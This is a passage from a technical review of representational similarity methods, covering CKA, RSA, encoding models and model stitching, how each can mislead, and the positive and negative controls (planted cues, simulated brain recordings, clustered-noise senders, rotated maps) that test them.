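The pixel networks of Dujmović and colleagues pass a stricter check, because their accuracy without the pixel was near chance. But accuracy measures only what reaches the output, and a hidden layer can contain information that the network never uses. Lampinen and colleagues found this in an untrained network, where a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The pixel networks might likewise have kept information about the objects, which could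 have produced the high RSA score. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the score should then have stayed high when they moved the pixels to other positions, but it fell.

Requiring separate outputs gives firmer evidence that a feature is present. Lampinen and colleagues also tested the feature's causal role. They computed the average difference in activations between inputs with and without the feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the other one unchanged, except after extremely large shifts to the hard feature. Such tests can show that two networks both use a feature, but not that they have nothing else in common, so planted cues make better positive controls than negative ones. Stitching between networks trained on different cues has the same limitation, but planting features directly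 in the activations avoids it. Later sections cover both methods.

### Superposition

Researchers can read from the weights of a very small network which features it represents. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) used such networks in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each neuron responding to several features.

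The researchers trained networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to reproduce 64 features, each of which was active 10 per cent of the time. Two copies with different seeds represented many of the same features (nearly all 64 with 32 neurons), but distributed them differently over their neurons. When they compared how individual neurons combined the shared features, almost every neuron's best match in the other copy had a correlation below 0.5. Two neurons that share a feature correlate less if one of them also responds to other features. For example, if a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match responds equally to that feature and two others, all independent, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58.

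Matching individual neurons is a strict criterion, and CKA doesn't depend on how a network divides features among neurons as long as the geometry stays the same. But superposition changes the geometry too. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analysed networks whose m activations are weighted sums of F features, y = Wz, where z lists the features and W holds the weights. They assumed that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With many inputs,

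linear CKA ≈ ⟨G₁, G₂⟩ / (‖G₁‖ · ‖G₂‖), with G = WᵀW

Here ⟨G₁, G₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The table G records how much the directions of any two features overlap in a network, so the score depends on how the two networks pack their features together. If both have the same features but unrelated Gaussian random weights, the formula gives on average about

linear CKA ≈ m / (m + F + 1)

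With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, this limit is 0.09. RSA has the same limit, and linear regression from one network to the other also does badly. The networks can still retain all the information, because sparse features can be recovered exactly from far fewer neurons than there are features. The number of neurons required is proportional to k · ln(F/k), where F is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. For ten active features out of 1,000, that expression equals about 46.

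Superposition can also reverse a ranking. By the same calculation, two networks that share only half of their 1,000 features but have 300 neurons each would score 0.12, above the 0.09 for the smaller networks with identical features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations. They don't conclude that the indices are faulty, since the low CKA score correctly reflects a difference in geometry. The false negative arises when a researcher reads that score as a lack of common features.

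Both groups tried to undo the effect by comparing the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In the small networks of Longon and colleagues, this greatly raised the matching score for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8 neurons, where the two copies shared few features to begin with. Untrained autoencoders of the same size controlled for the larger number of latents and their sparsity. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, autoencoders trained without access to the true features recovered most of the lost similarity when there were enough neurons to make recovery possible.

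Results for full-sized networks are more mixed. Longon and colleagues compared two seeds each of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Switching from neurons to latents raised the matching score at both layers they tested in the transformer. In ResNet-50, it raised the score at a late layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. With linear regression, replacing only the first network's neurons with latents generally improved predictions of the second network's neurons. Replacing the neurons in both networks lowered the score, although clean recovery of the same features should have raised it. The researchers suspect that the two autoencoders' errors add up.

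The same substitution improved predictions of human brain scans by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may be constructing new representations instead of recovering existing features.

Liu and colleagues also compared the pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP, and found that one model's latents usually predicted the other's activations better than the first model's neurons did. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, so each model's latents also had to reconstruct the other model's activations. This gives the latents an advantage over neurons even without superposition. Their theory also assumes that different networks pack features in unrelated ways. They note a partial counterexample in biology, where some kinds of neurons respond in strikingly similar ways across individuals and species.

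If the theory holds for large models, it offers another explanation for the rise in similarity with model size. Wider models compress their features less, so their CKA could be higher even if they had learned the same features as smaller ones. Calibrating against shuffled inputs would not remove this trend, because the trend comes from a real link between the representations.

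## Recovering a known source network from simulated brain recordings

Neuroscientists also use a control in which they know the whole network, rather than just one feature planted in it. They take a trained network, the source, and treat its activations as brain recordings. They then score several candidate networks against these activations, just as they would with real recordings. The candidate that matches the source should score highest.

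*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) scored a range of image networks on recordings from four areas of the macaque visual cortex. In three of those areas, the scores of very different architectures had a standard deviation below 0.03. Either the architectures are about equally good models of the cortex, or the scores don't reflect the differences between them. Real recordings can't settle this because nobody knows which candidate is right, so the control uses recordings simulated from a known network.

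### Six architectures without noise

Han and colleagues used six candidate networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, and CORnet-S adds recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, built around attention, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 uses neither convolution nor attention. The source had the same architecture and training data as one of the candidates but a different random seed, except when it was the Mixer, where the matching candidate had the same weights as the source.

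They sampled 3,000 neurons from each source layer, showed the networks 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects and added no noise. These conditions are more favorable than in real brain recordings. They roughly estimate that electrodes cover so little of a brain area that the equivalent would be 1 to 200 neurons per layer.

The first score was a linear encoding model, the standard tool for comparing networks with brains. It predicts the recorded activations Y from a candidate layer's activations X with the weights B that minimise

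‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

where λ penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new pictures. Han and colleagues took the median over neurons and used each candidate's best layer.

The correct candidate scored highest for most source layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When the source was ResNet18, for example, the encoding model could give CORnet-S the highest score. A neuroscientist would have concluded that the simulated brain had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. In other layers, the correct candidate scored highest, but its margin was not statistically significant.

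Linear CKA gave the correct candidate the highest score for every source network tested, though some other candidates scored nearly as high. The correct candidate's lead grew when the simulated recordings included all the neurons instead of 3,000.

To study the choice of pictures, they used an identifiability index:

(score of correct candidate − mean score of the others) / (score of correct candidate + mean score of the others)

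The index can be positive even when the correct candidate doesn't score highest. If the correct candidate scores 0.70, another scores 0.75 and the other four score 0.40 each, the index is 0.20.

The index was higher for realistic pictures than for images of texture and noise, and it rose with depth. Photographs collected from the web gave an index at least as high as ImageNet, on which all the networks had trained. Texture and noise images gave a low index even for early layers, although brain benchmarks use such images for early visual areas. But this set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000. Two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 20 would have an average CKA of 0.15 with 135 images and 0.007 with 3,000. The encoding model also had far fewer examples to learn from, so the low index may be due to the number of images rather than their content.

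### Architectural traits

No candidate is a copy of the brain, so a more realistic test is to leave the source's architecture out of the candidates and see whether the scores still reveal its general type. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three sources: VGG13, ResNet34 and the transformer ViT-L/16. With CKA, the two types' scores did not differ significantly for one layer of VGG13, seven of ResNet34 and seven of ViT-L/16. With the encoding model, they did not differ significantly for three, six and one. Scores varied so much within each type that a study with only a few candidates could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Han and colleagues did not run a comparable test for recurrence, where the evidence is the confusion between ResNet18 and CORnet-S.

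Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, got a more favourable result with 35 image networks from six families. For each index they computed

d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / typical standard deviation

which was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear regression. Values above 2 conventionally count as strong separation.

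Their families were easier to tell apart. One contained four sizes of VGG, and Swin transformers, which borrow ideas from convolutional networks, had their own family, whereas Han and colleagues had grouped them with the other transformers. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also found that measures of linearly accessible information separate families weakly, and suggests that this information may simply be more consistent across families. If so, a regression score that fails to separate the families is accurate but can't show which architecture a brain resembles.

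### Simulated brain scans

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, tested RSA with simulated noise and measurement. They tried to identify a layer of AlexNet from artificial brain scans:

1. Show AlexNet randomly chosen natural pictures and record one layer.
2. Turn the activations into voxels, the small volumes that a brain scanner measures. Each voxel averages neurons around a random location, with random weights for the different features.
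3. Simulate the slow response of blood flow, add noise, and estimate each voxel's response to each picture as in a real study.
4. Use RSA to compare these responses with every layer of AlexNet.

A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in about 1.5 per cent of comparisons, and in 0.3 per cent of simulations when both the pictures and the simulated subjects varied. These error rates do not measure how often the true layer came first, because an analysis that never found a significant difference would have an error rate of 0. The task was also easier than the one Han and colleagues set, because the candidates included the layer that had produced the data, with the same weights.

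The low error rates depend on which statistical test is used. In a separate simulation, Schütt and colleagues made two models equally accurate over 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set of those stimuli for each experiment. With tests that accounted only for differences between subjects, one model was wrongly judged better in up to 60 per cent of experiments with 40 subjects. One model fits a small set of stimuli better by chance, and because every subject sees the same set, adding subjects only makes that advantage look more certain.

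The remedy is to resample both subjects and stimuli, but doing this naively counts the measurement noise three times. Let S be the variance due to the choice of subjects, C the variance due to the choice of stimuli, and N the noise. Resampling subjects alone gives S + N, resampling stimuli alone gives C + N, and resampling both gives S + C + 3N. The correct total follows from combining the three:

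2[(S + N) + (C + N)] − (S + C + 3N) = S + C + N

This estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. In the simulation with two equally good models, it kept false positives below 5 per cent.

When the analysis ignored how voxels average over neurons, it systematically selected the wrong layer, and this failure was unrelated to sample size. Models with an adjustable amount of averaging largely solved the problem, so some flexibility can be necessary to identify the correct layer.

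### When the fit is too flexible

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) showed that too much flexibility causes the opposite problem, using human judgements instead of brain recordings. It simulated an experiment in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 image models to predict 4.5 million real choices. They also made the models' choices as variable as those of people, who agree with the majority about 68 per cent of the time. They then generated artificial choices from one model and tested how well all 20 predicted them, with each model's transformation refitted from scratch.

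With a few thousand trials, the comparison identified the model that had generated the data less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. It was right less than half the time with 100,000 trials, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP was wrongly chosen especially often. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

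The model that generated the data can score below another model because its transformation has to be relearned from noisy choices. Sources whose geometry had changed most during the original fit to human data had the smallest leads over other models. The fitting procedure penalises departures from a model's original geometry, which may favour models that start closer to the human pattern.

Less flexible transformations made the source easier to identify in simulations, but the models then predicted data from real people less accurately. The source's broad traits were not much easier to recover than its identity. In a larger set of 30 models, the best-fitting model shared the source's type of architecture only 70 per cent of the time, even though there were just two types. Avitan and Golan caution that the trade-off could be milder or more severe for neural recordings.

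### High scores without the relevant variables

A candidate can also score well while carrying less information about the task than the recorded neurons do. Cloos and colleagues found this for both linear regression and CKA by adjusting random numbers until they resembled monkey recordings. Even when they tested the regression on new experimental conditions and penalised large weights, some settings gave scores near 1 to adjusted data that still lacked some of this information.

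No single threshold would solve this. For one recording, the score at which the artificial data contained most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index. A score of 0.5 based on Procrustes distance was enough for that recording, but a recording from a similar experiment required more than 0.8.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, also found that a model can predict neural activity well without recovering the mechanism that produces it. They simulated a zebrafish larva with 36 neural units and known wiring, then used a language model to write and improve programs that predicted its neural activity. The best program beat standard forecasting methods on new data from the three kinds of visual motion used in training. It failed on a fourth kind, and the connections it implied between units did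 not match the real ones. When the researchers specified which connections existed, the search found models that also predicted activity for the fourth kind and recovered the connections' signs and approximate strengths.

Without access to what the fish saw, even the true circuit predicted activity less accurately than a baseline that assumed activity would stay at its recent average. The circuit needs visual input to stay active, so its predictions decayed to the resting level.

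### Inferences about the brain

These results weaken arguments that infer the brain's architecture from a brain score. Han and colleagues give two examples. Kar and colleagues argued in 2019 that object recognition relies on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better. Nonaka and colleagues found in 2021 that purely feedforward networks resembled the brain more than networks with branching or skip connections, and concluded that feedforward connections are important in the brain. Either conclusion may still be true, and Kar and colleagues had other evidence. But an encoding model that misidentifies ResNet18 as a recurrent network under ideal conditions can't support such a claim by itself.

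The same caution applies to claims about what the brain computes. Researchers have taken language models' brain scores as evidence that brains, like these models, predict upcoming words or compress information. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* reports that neither a measure of word predictability nor a measure of compression followed the pattern of brain scores across layers.

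### More data, better stimuli and other maps

Defenders of model-brain comparison reply that the approach is sound but the experiments need improving. Han and colleagues themselves suggest that more natural images and more recorded neurons would make identification more reliable. In the simulations of Schütt and colleagues, models became steadily easier to tell apart as the number of subjects, stimuli and repetitions grew. Schütt and colleagues could also tell areas of the human brain apart using real scans of five people, given at least 30 pictures and 16 scanning runs. However, more data mainly reduces noise. It did not bring recovery above 80 per cent for Avitan and Golan, and it can't correct a wrong assumption about voxels.

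Better-chosen stimuli are more promising. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. They adjusted pairs of artificial faces to make the networks disagree. For each possible source, they computed the gap

g = score of a second copy of the source − score of its best rival

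and maximised the average of −exp(−10g). Raising g from −0.1 to 0.1, which turns a wrong answer into a right one, is worth about seven times as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.3. In simulations with a third copy as the source and added noise, these faces identified the source more often than random faces did, for all three types of face they tested.

They then collected judgements from 864 people. With random front-facing computer-generated faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted the judgements. With the adjusted faces, four networks clearly beat the other two. But the best network depended on the type of face, so even stimuli that separate the networks may not show which is best for faces in general. A network trained to identify people from photographs did significantly worse than four others on random computer-generated faces seen from different angles,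 but beat all five on random photorealistic faces.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue that accurate prediction need not come at the expense of identification. They propose comparing a model with a brain through the strictest kind of map that still predicts one animal's brain accurately from another's. To look for such a map, they simulated a population of animals with copies of AlexNet that differed only in seed. Linear regression predicted one copy's middle layers only moderately well from another's. The copies' activations were almost linearly related before each layer's nonlinear step, but less so after it. A map that undid this step, applied a linear transformation and redid the step improved both the predictions and the separation between layers.

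This may explain why Han and colleagues' encoding model predicted a macaque's neurons from AlexNet about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. They took this as a sign that such scores are near their ceiling, but the score between the two networks could be low partly because the map can't account for the nonlinear step.

Thobani and colleagues also found that soft matching separated layers less well than linear regression, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it separated model families better. The two tests measure different abilities. Soft matching gives low scores even when comparing the same layer in two copies of a network, which makes that layer hard to recognise across copies.

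Their other proposal is to predict in both directions. Predicting human brain scans from the models barely separated the candidates, but predicting the models' activations from the scans separated them strongly. A model scores poorly in the second direction if it has features with no counterpart in the brain. The comparison favoured networks whose units have a spatial layout, which earlier work had also found to be the most brain-like. But it used real brains, so there was no known source to check the result against. A model could also score poorly because its features correspond to neurons that the recording missed, and Thobani and colleagues leave the effect of incomplete recordings to future work.

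*Only Brains Align with Brains* found that, with linear regression, the best of 47 vision models predicted people's brain scans at least as well as other people's scans did, and that quite different models tied for first place in most brain regions. The paper keeps this map from model to brain but proposes an added requirement that a model matching one region also reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to all the others. These patterns were stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

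## Controls for stitching and other fitted maps

Stitching feeds the output of a fitted map into the rest of a second network, whereas a regression from a network's activations to brain recordings ends with a prediction. In 2021, two groups independently used stitching to argue that well-trained networks learn similar representations.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak describe two extremes in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each network solves its task with internals that are incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. In that second scenario, the lower layers of one good network should work in another, and those of a better network should improve a weaker one.

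Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions with stitches trained on task labels, always joining layers at the same depth. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the stitched network minus the error of the intact receiver. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points between networks with different seeds, and at most about 5 between a network trained on labelled images and networks that had first learned features from unlabelled ones. Stitching in lower layers trained on 25,000 images also improved a network trained on 10,000.

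CKA was less consistent than stitching. For one pair of networks, one trained with labels and the other without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues see this as an advantage of stitching, because a layer may contain neurons that are useless for the task. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer, but a stitch can discard them.

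Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, reached a similar conclusion for convolutional networks with different starting weights. They trained their stitches to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities instead of the labels, and found that this made little difference. On ResNet-20, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers, and at the worst layer they had 80 per cent of the receiver's accuracy.

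### The first controls

A stitch that is too powerful could learn the task by itself and make any sender look compatible. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained sender to a trained receiver. The penalty was high, especially in the deeper layers, so the stitch was not learning the task by itself. The receiver had to be frozen for this control to work, because when they fine-tuned all its upper layers, the result could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

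They also trained senders on CIFAR-10 with 10, 50 or 100 per cent random labels. The first half of the sender's layers worked about as well as those of a normal network when 10 or 50 per cent of the labels were random, but not when all of them were.

Csiszárik and colleagues checked that the stitch was necessary by joining the two halves without one. On CIFAR-10, the average cross-entropy between the joined network's outputs and the receiver's was 4.7 to 7.0, depending on the architecture. This is worse than giving all ten classes equal probability, which would have scored 2.3.

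Their most instructive baseline was for a stitch between networks trained on different tasks. The sender had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the receiver had learned to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces. At the last layer they tested, the stitched network kept 97.0 per cent of the receiver's accuracy. But always giving the more common answer for each attribute would achieve 87.6 per cent of that accuracy. The stitch therefore recovered about three-quarters of what the receiver had learned beyond those common answers, which is still impressive but less so than keeping 97 per cent would be.

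These controls show that a stitch can't turn arbitrary activations into good ones. None of them used a sender that performed well on its own task but was known to rely on different information than the receiver does.

### Distant layers

The first warning came from the same kind of experiment with more combinations of layers. Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network to every block of every other, 256 ordered pairs of networks in all. They expected each layer to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth. Instead, layer i of a sender with I layers fitted layer j of a receiver with J layers whenever

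j/J ≤ i/I

A layer near the end of one network could feed a layer near the start of another, but stitches from early sender layers to late receiver layers did much worse. Csiszárik and colleagues had also stitched across depths, but when the layers differed in size, they stitched only from earlier layers to later ones, so they had little chance to see that late layers could feed early ones.

Untrained networks again gave low accuracy, except in a few cases near the input or output. Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The late layers may still hold all the information the receiver needs, which could be little more than the picture's class, or the stitch may be "hacking" the receiver with activations unlike its normal ones. They tested the second explanation by training another stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations and comparing the two stitches' outputs. The label-trained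 stitch's outputs were usually farther from the normal activations, but not by the orders of magnitude they had expected, and they left the question open.

### A layer stitched to itself

Balogh and Jelasity added a control whose correct answer is known by stitching layers within one network. Each layer should fit itself better than any other layer. The table gives the percentage of layers that did, and the percentage that best matched the layer at the same depth in a network with a different seed. Direct matching appears twice, once for each of its two scores.

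| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two seeds, ResNet-18 | Two seeds, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

The failure of task-loss matching within one network is striking because training started from a perfect solution. Balogh and Jelasity initialised each stitch by direct matching, which gives the identity map when a layer is matched to itself, and training then moved the stitch away from that map.

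Most stitches had excellent accuracy, even between distant layers, so tiny differences in accuracy can decide which layer ranks first. The 63.8 per cent therefore means that the score hardly distinguishes layers, not that it is much higher for a wrong layer than for the right one.

Direct matching passes the same-network test but does poorly at comparing two vision transformers. Its accuracy score there was barely better than guessing, and even its remaining error identified only a quarter of the layers. As with CKA's layer identification results, this may partly be because the layers don't really correspond.

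### Activations the receiver never normally gets

Balogh and Jelasity also tested the hacking hypothesis more directly than Hernandez and colleagues had. For each receiver layer, they trained a detector network to distinguish the layer's activations for CIFAR-10 pictures from its activations for a large set of unrelated pictures. They then gave the detector the output of a stitch and used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well it separated that output from normal activations. The area is 0.5 if the detector can't tell the two apart and 1 if it separates them completely.

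For most layer pairs, the detector separated the output of label-trained stitches from normal activations almost completely, even though the stitched networks were accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers received abnormal activations even when stitched to themselves. With direct matching, accuracy was high when activations were normal and low when they were abnormal.

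Csiszárik and colleagues had observed the same freedom in a different way. They stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the stitch to lower the CKA between its output and the layer's normal activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. In their ordinary stitching experiments, the stitch's output also moved further from the receiver's activations as training improved the stitched network's performance.

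A receiver evidently gives correct answers for many activations it never normally gets, so the success of a label-trained stitch is weak evidence that two layers are alike. Balogh and Jelasity think its failure is still good evidence that the layers differ, but this holds only if training found the best map. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the same stitches from 50 random starting points, and some runs got stuck at poor solutions. They treat the accuracy of a stitched network as a lower bound on compatibility.

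### Direct matching and accuracy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between geometry and function. They evaluated it in two tests with Ding and colleagues' rank-correlation method, using probe accuracy to measure behaviour. The first test removed more and more principal components from a layer's representation, and the second varied the seed and depth. They ran both tests on ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti with three datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation across these six settings.

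| Index | Components removed | Seed and depth varied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 0.75 to 0.91 | not significant to 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | not significant to 0.99 |

The accuracy of directly matched stitches was the most consistent of the five measures. It has an advantage in this test because the probe and the stitched network both measure how well a simple map can extract the same labels. Procrustes distance, which had done well for Ding and colleagues, was unreliable here. Its correlation across seeds and depths was not significant for vision transformers trained on house numbers.

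### Senders that rely on a different cue

The missing negative control came from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained networks on four versions:

- **Correlated.** Each digit has its own background colour.
- **Digit.** Colours are random, and the label is the digit.
- **Colour.** Colours and digits are combined at random, and the label is the colour.
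- **Colour-only.** The picture is a plain colour with no digit.

They first followed the standard procedure of Bansal and colleagues, with the Digit network as the receiver. They trained and tested the stitches on Correlated pictures, which every sender could classify by its own cue. All senders, including those trained to classify colours, passed at every layer, and the stitched networks were more accurate than the receiver alone.

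This doesn't prove that a representation of colour can replace one of shape, because the Correlated pictures contain digits, and a network trained on colours may pass on information about shape even if it never uses it. Smith and colleagues ruled out this explanation by stitching the Colour-only network to a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and by training and testing the stitch on plain colours, which contain no digits. The receiver classified digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy, and the stitched network classified colours with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer.

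They then replaced the sender with clustered noise, made by drawing a random vector for each of ten classes and adding noise to it to produce thousands of examples. Stitches from this clustered noise to the Digit network also passed at every layer.

In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch could turn the network's representation of a 7 into that of an 8, particularly in the later layers, even though the network must represent the two differently to tell them apart.

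The same approach worked only partly for ResNet-50 networks trained on harder data. One was trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have misleading textures, so the network has to rely on shape. Another classified recordings of ten bird species, converted to images. The table gives the accuracy of the stitched networks at six points, from earliest to latest, next to the accuracy Smith and colleagues required for a pass.

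| Sender and receiver | Accuracy at the six points, % | Required, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise to ImageNet network | 5, 4, 97, 100, 100, 100 | 76 |
| ImageNet network to Stylized network | 58, 59, 62, 65, 70, 74 | 60 |
| Stylized network to ImageNet network | 11, 11, 18, 30, 45, 49 | 76 |
| ImageNet network to birdsong network | 15, 19, 25, 46, 76, 88 | 78 |

For the birdsong receiver, the pictures came from ten ImageNet classes, and the stitch assigned each class to a bird. The stitched network passed only at the last point. The Stylized sender failed at every point, which Smith and colleagues attribute to its low accuracy on its own pictures (56 per cent). They did not tune the training of these stitches, so longer training might reverse some early failures.

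### New labels and clusters

An obvious objection is that most of these stitches learned a new task. Bansal and colleagues compared networks on a task both could already do, while a stitch from plain colours to a digit classifier has to use labels to learn that red means 0 and green means 1, and nobody had claimed that such a stitch would fail. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from the original procedure and say they did so to rule out leaked information.

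The first of their two main experiments follows the standard procedure, but information about shape could have leaked through the colour network. The second rules out any leak but trains the stitch on new labels. Together they make it hard to argue that a good stitch shows the networks share information, because a stitch trained on labels doesn't need any shared information to work well.

Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked largely because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, one per class. When they added more noise to the artificial clusters, the accuracy of the stitched networks fell. The algebra supports them. Let c₁ to c₁₀ be the centres of ten clusters and t₁ to t₁₀ any ten activations that the receiver assigns to the right classes. If the space has at least nine dimensions and the centres are in general position, there is always an affine map T with

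T(cᵢ) = tᵢ for every class i

Such a map sends every tight cluster close to its target, regardless of what produced the clusters. In convolutional networks, the stitch has less freedom because it applies the same map at every image position, which may have contributed to the failures in early layers.

Even the clusters hardly matter at the last point in the table. There, the receiver is only average pooling and a linear classifier, so the stitch and the receiver together are a linear classifier of the sender's features. The birdsong network contributed almost nothing to the 88 per cent. Likewise, the 74 per cent for the Stylized receiver is close to the ImageNet sender's own accuracy of 76 per cent.

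The original evidence for convergence looks weaker at both ends of the network. In the first few layers, even an untrained sender can do well, because a simple map can undo most of the sender's changes to the image. In the last layers, all good classifiers separate the classes, so class clusters alone could explain the match. The middle layers provide the best evidence, since untrained senders fail there and the classes are not yet well separated.

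Bansal and colleagues' second conclusion, that one representation is better than another if it improves the receiver, also loses support. The Colour sender improved the Digit receiver, and at some layers the Digit sender improved the Colour receiver, but two representations can't each be better than the other. A network stitched to itself also became more accurate, so the stitch must have added some processing of its own.

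### Invariance-aware stitching

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a repair that tests which differences between pictures each network ignores. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a training picture x and record the sender's activations at the layer before the stitch.
2. Start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
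3. Train the stitch on x′, so that the stitched network responds as the intact receiver responds to x′.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary pictures.

The sender represents x′ and x the same way. If the receiver represents them differently, the stitch learns a wrong correspondence, and its score on ordinary pictures drops. For example, if the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel, x′ needs only that pixel to match a picture of a cat, and the rest can stay noise. A receiver that recognises cats from the rest of the picture responds to the noise, and the stitch learns to reproduce that response.

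Step 3 has to use the receiver's own response. Training on labels doesn't use that response, so x and x′ are interchangeable in that case. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this as a control on the generated pictures. Label-trained stitches scored about the same with either kind of picture, so the generated pictures had kept the class information.

One stitching experiment compared four senders with one receiver trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network first trained without labels, and a network trained on images with a pixel pattern that revealed the class. The last network was only slightly better than chance on images without the pattern. The score measured how well the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's.

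With ordinary stitching, even the pixel network scored high in the deep layers, whether the stitch was fitted by direct matching or by label training. This limits Balogh and Jelasity's recommendation, because a method can pass the same-network test and produce normal activations yet still fail to detect that two networks use different cues. With the generated pictures, agreement fell to chance for the pixel network, and it fell more steeply from each sender to the next in the expected order.

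A further control tested whether the stitch would exploit a cue that neither network had learned. The sender had learned ten ImageNet classes, and the researchers trained the stitch on CIFAR-10 pictures with added pixel patterns. They computed

excess agreement = agreement with the right patterns − agreement with patterns swapped between classes

Every form of ordinary stitching used the patterns, most strongly when each class had its pattern in a fixed place. The excess was much smaller with the generated pictures, and often close to 0.

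In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity used label-trained stitches to argue that ordinary networks are functionally similar to robust ones, which have learned to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. With the new method, however, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between the two kinds. Two robust networks were consistently more alike than any other pair.

The generated pictures are also the method's main weakness. They start as noise and may not resemble anything in the training data, and ordinary networks tend to respond to such pictures idiosyncratically. Two ordinary networks could therefore score low because they respond differently to these pictures, even if they process photographs in the same way. The control with the receiver itself can't reveal this, because both sides of the comparison then treat the same pictures as alike. Athanasiadis and colleagues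 concede that no definitive measure of functional similarity exists to check their results against. They tested only image classifiers, and no single way of training the stitch was best for all architectures.

### Rotated maps

Researchers also fit maps between networks without running the second network on the mapped activations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how to tell whether such a map is correct. It uses four pairs of layers from Pythia language models of different sizes. For each pair, a regression on half of the texts gives a linear map W from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's, and the other half is for testing.

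A map passes the first test, which is descriptive, if either the share of variance it explains on the test texts (R²) or the linear CKA between the two layers exceeds 0.5. The negative controls are five null cases in which the map or its target is wrong. The table gives medians over the four pairs, and its last column shows the result of a second test, described below.

| Case | R² | CKA | Transferred effect |
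|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| The same map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Inputs paired at random | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian target with matching covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Untrained target network | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A rotated map predicts the larger model's activations worse than their average would, so its R² is negative. The rotation doesn't change CKA. Over the four pairs, the descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 null cases.

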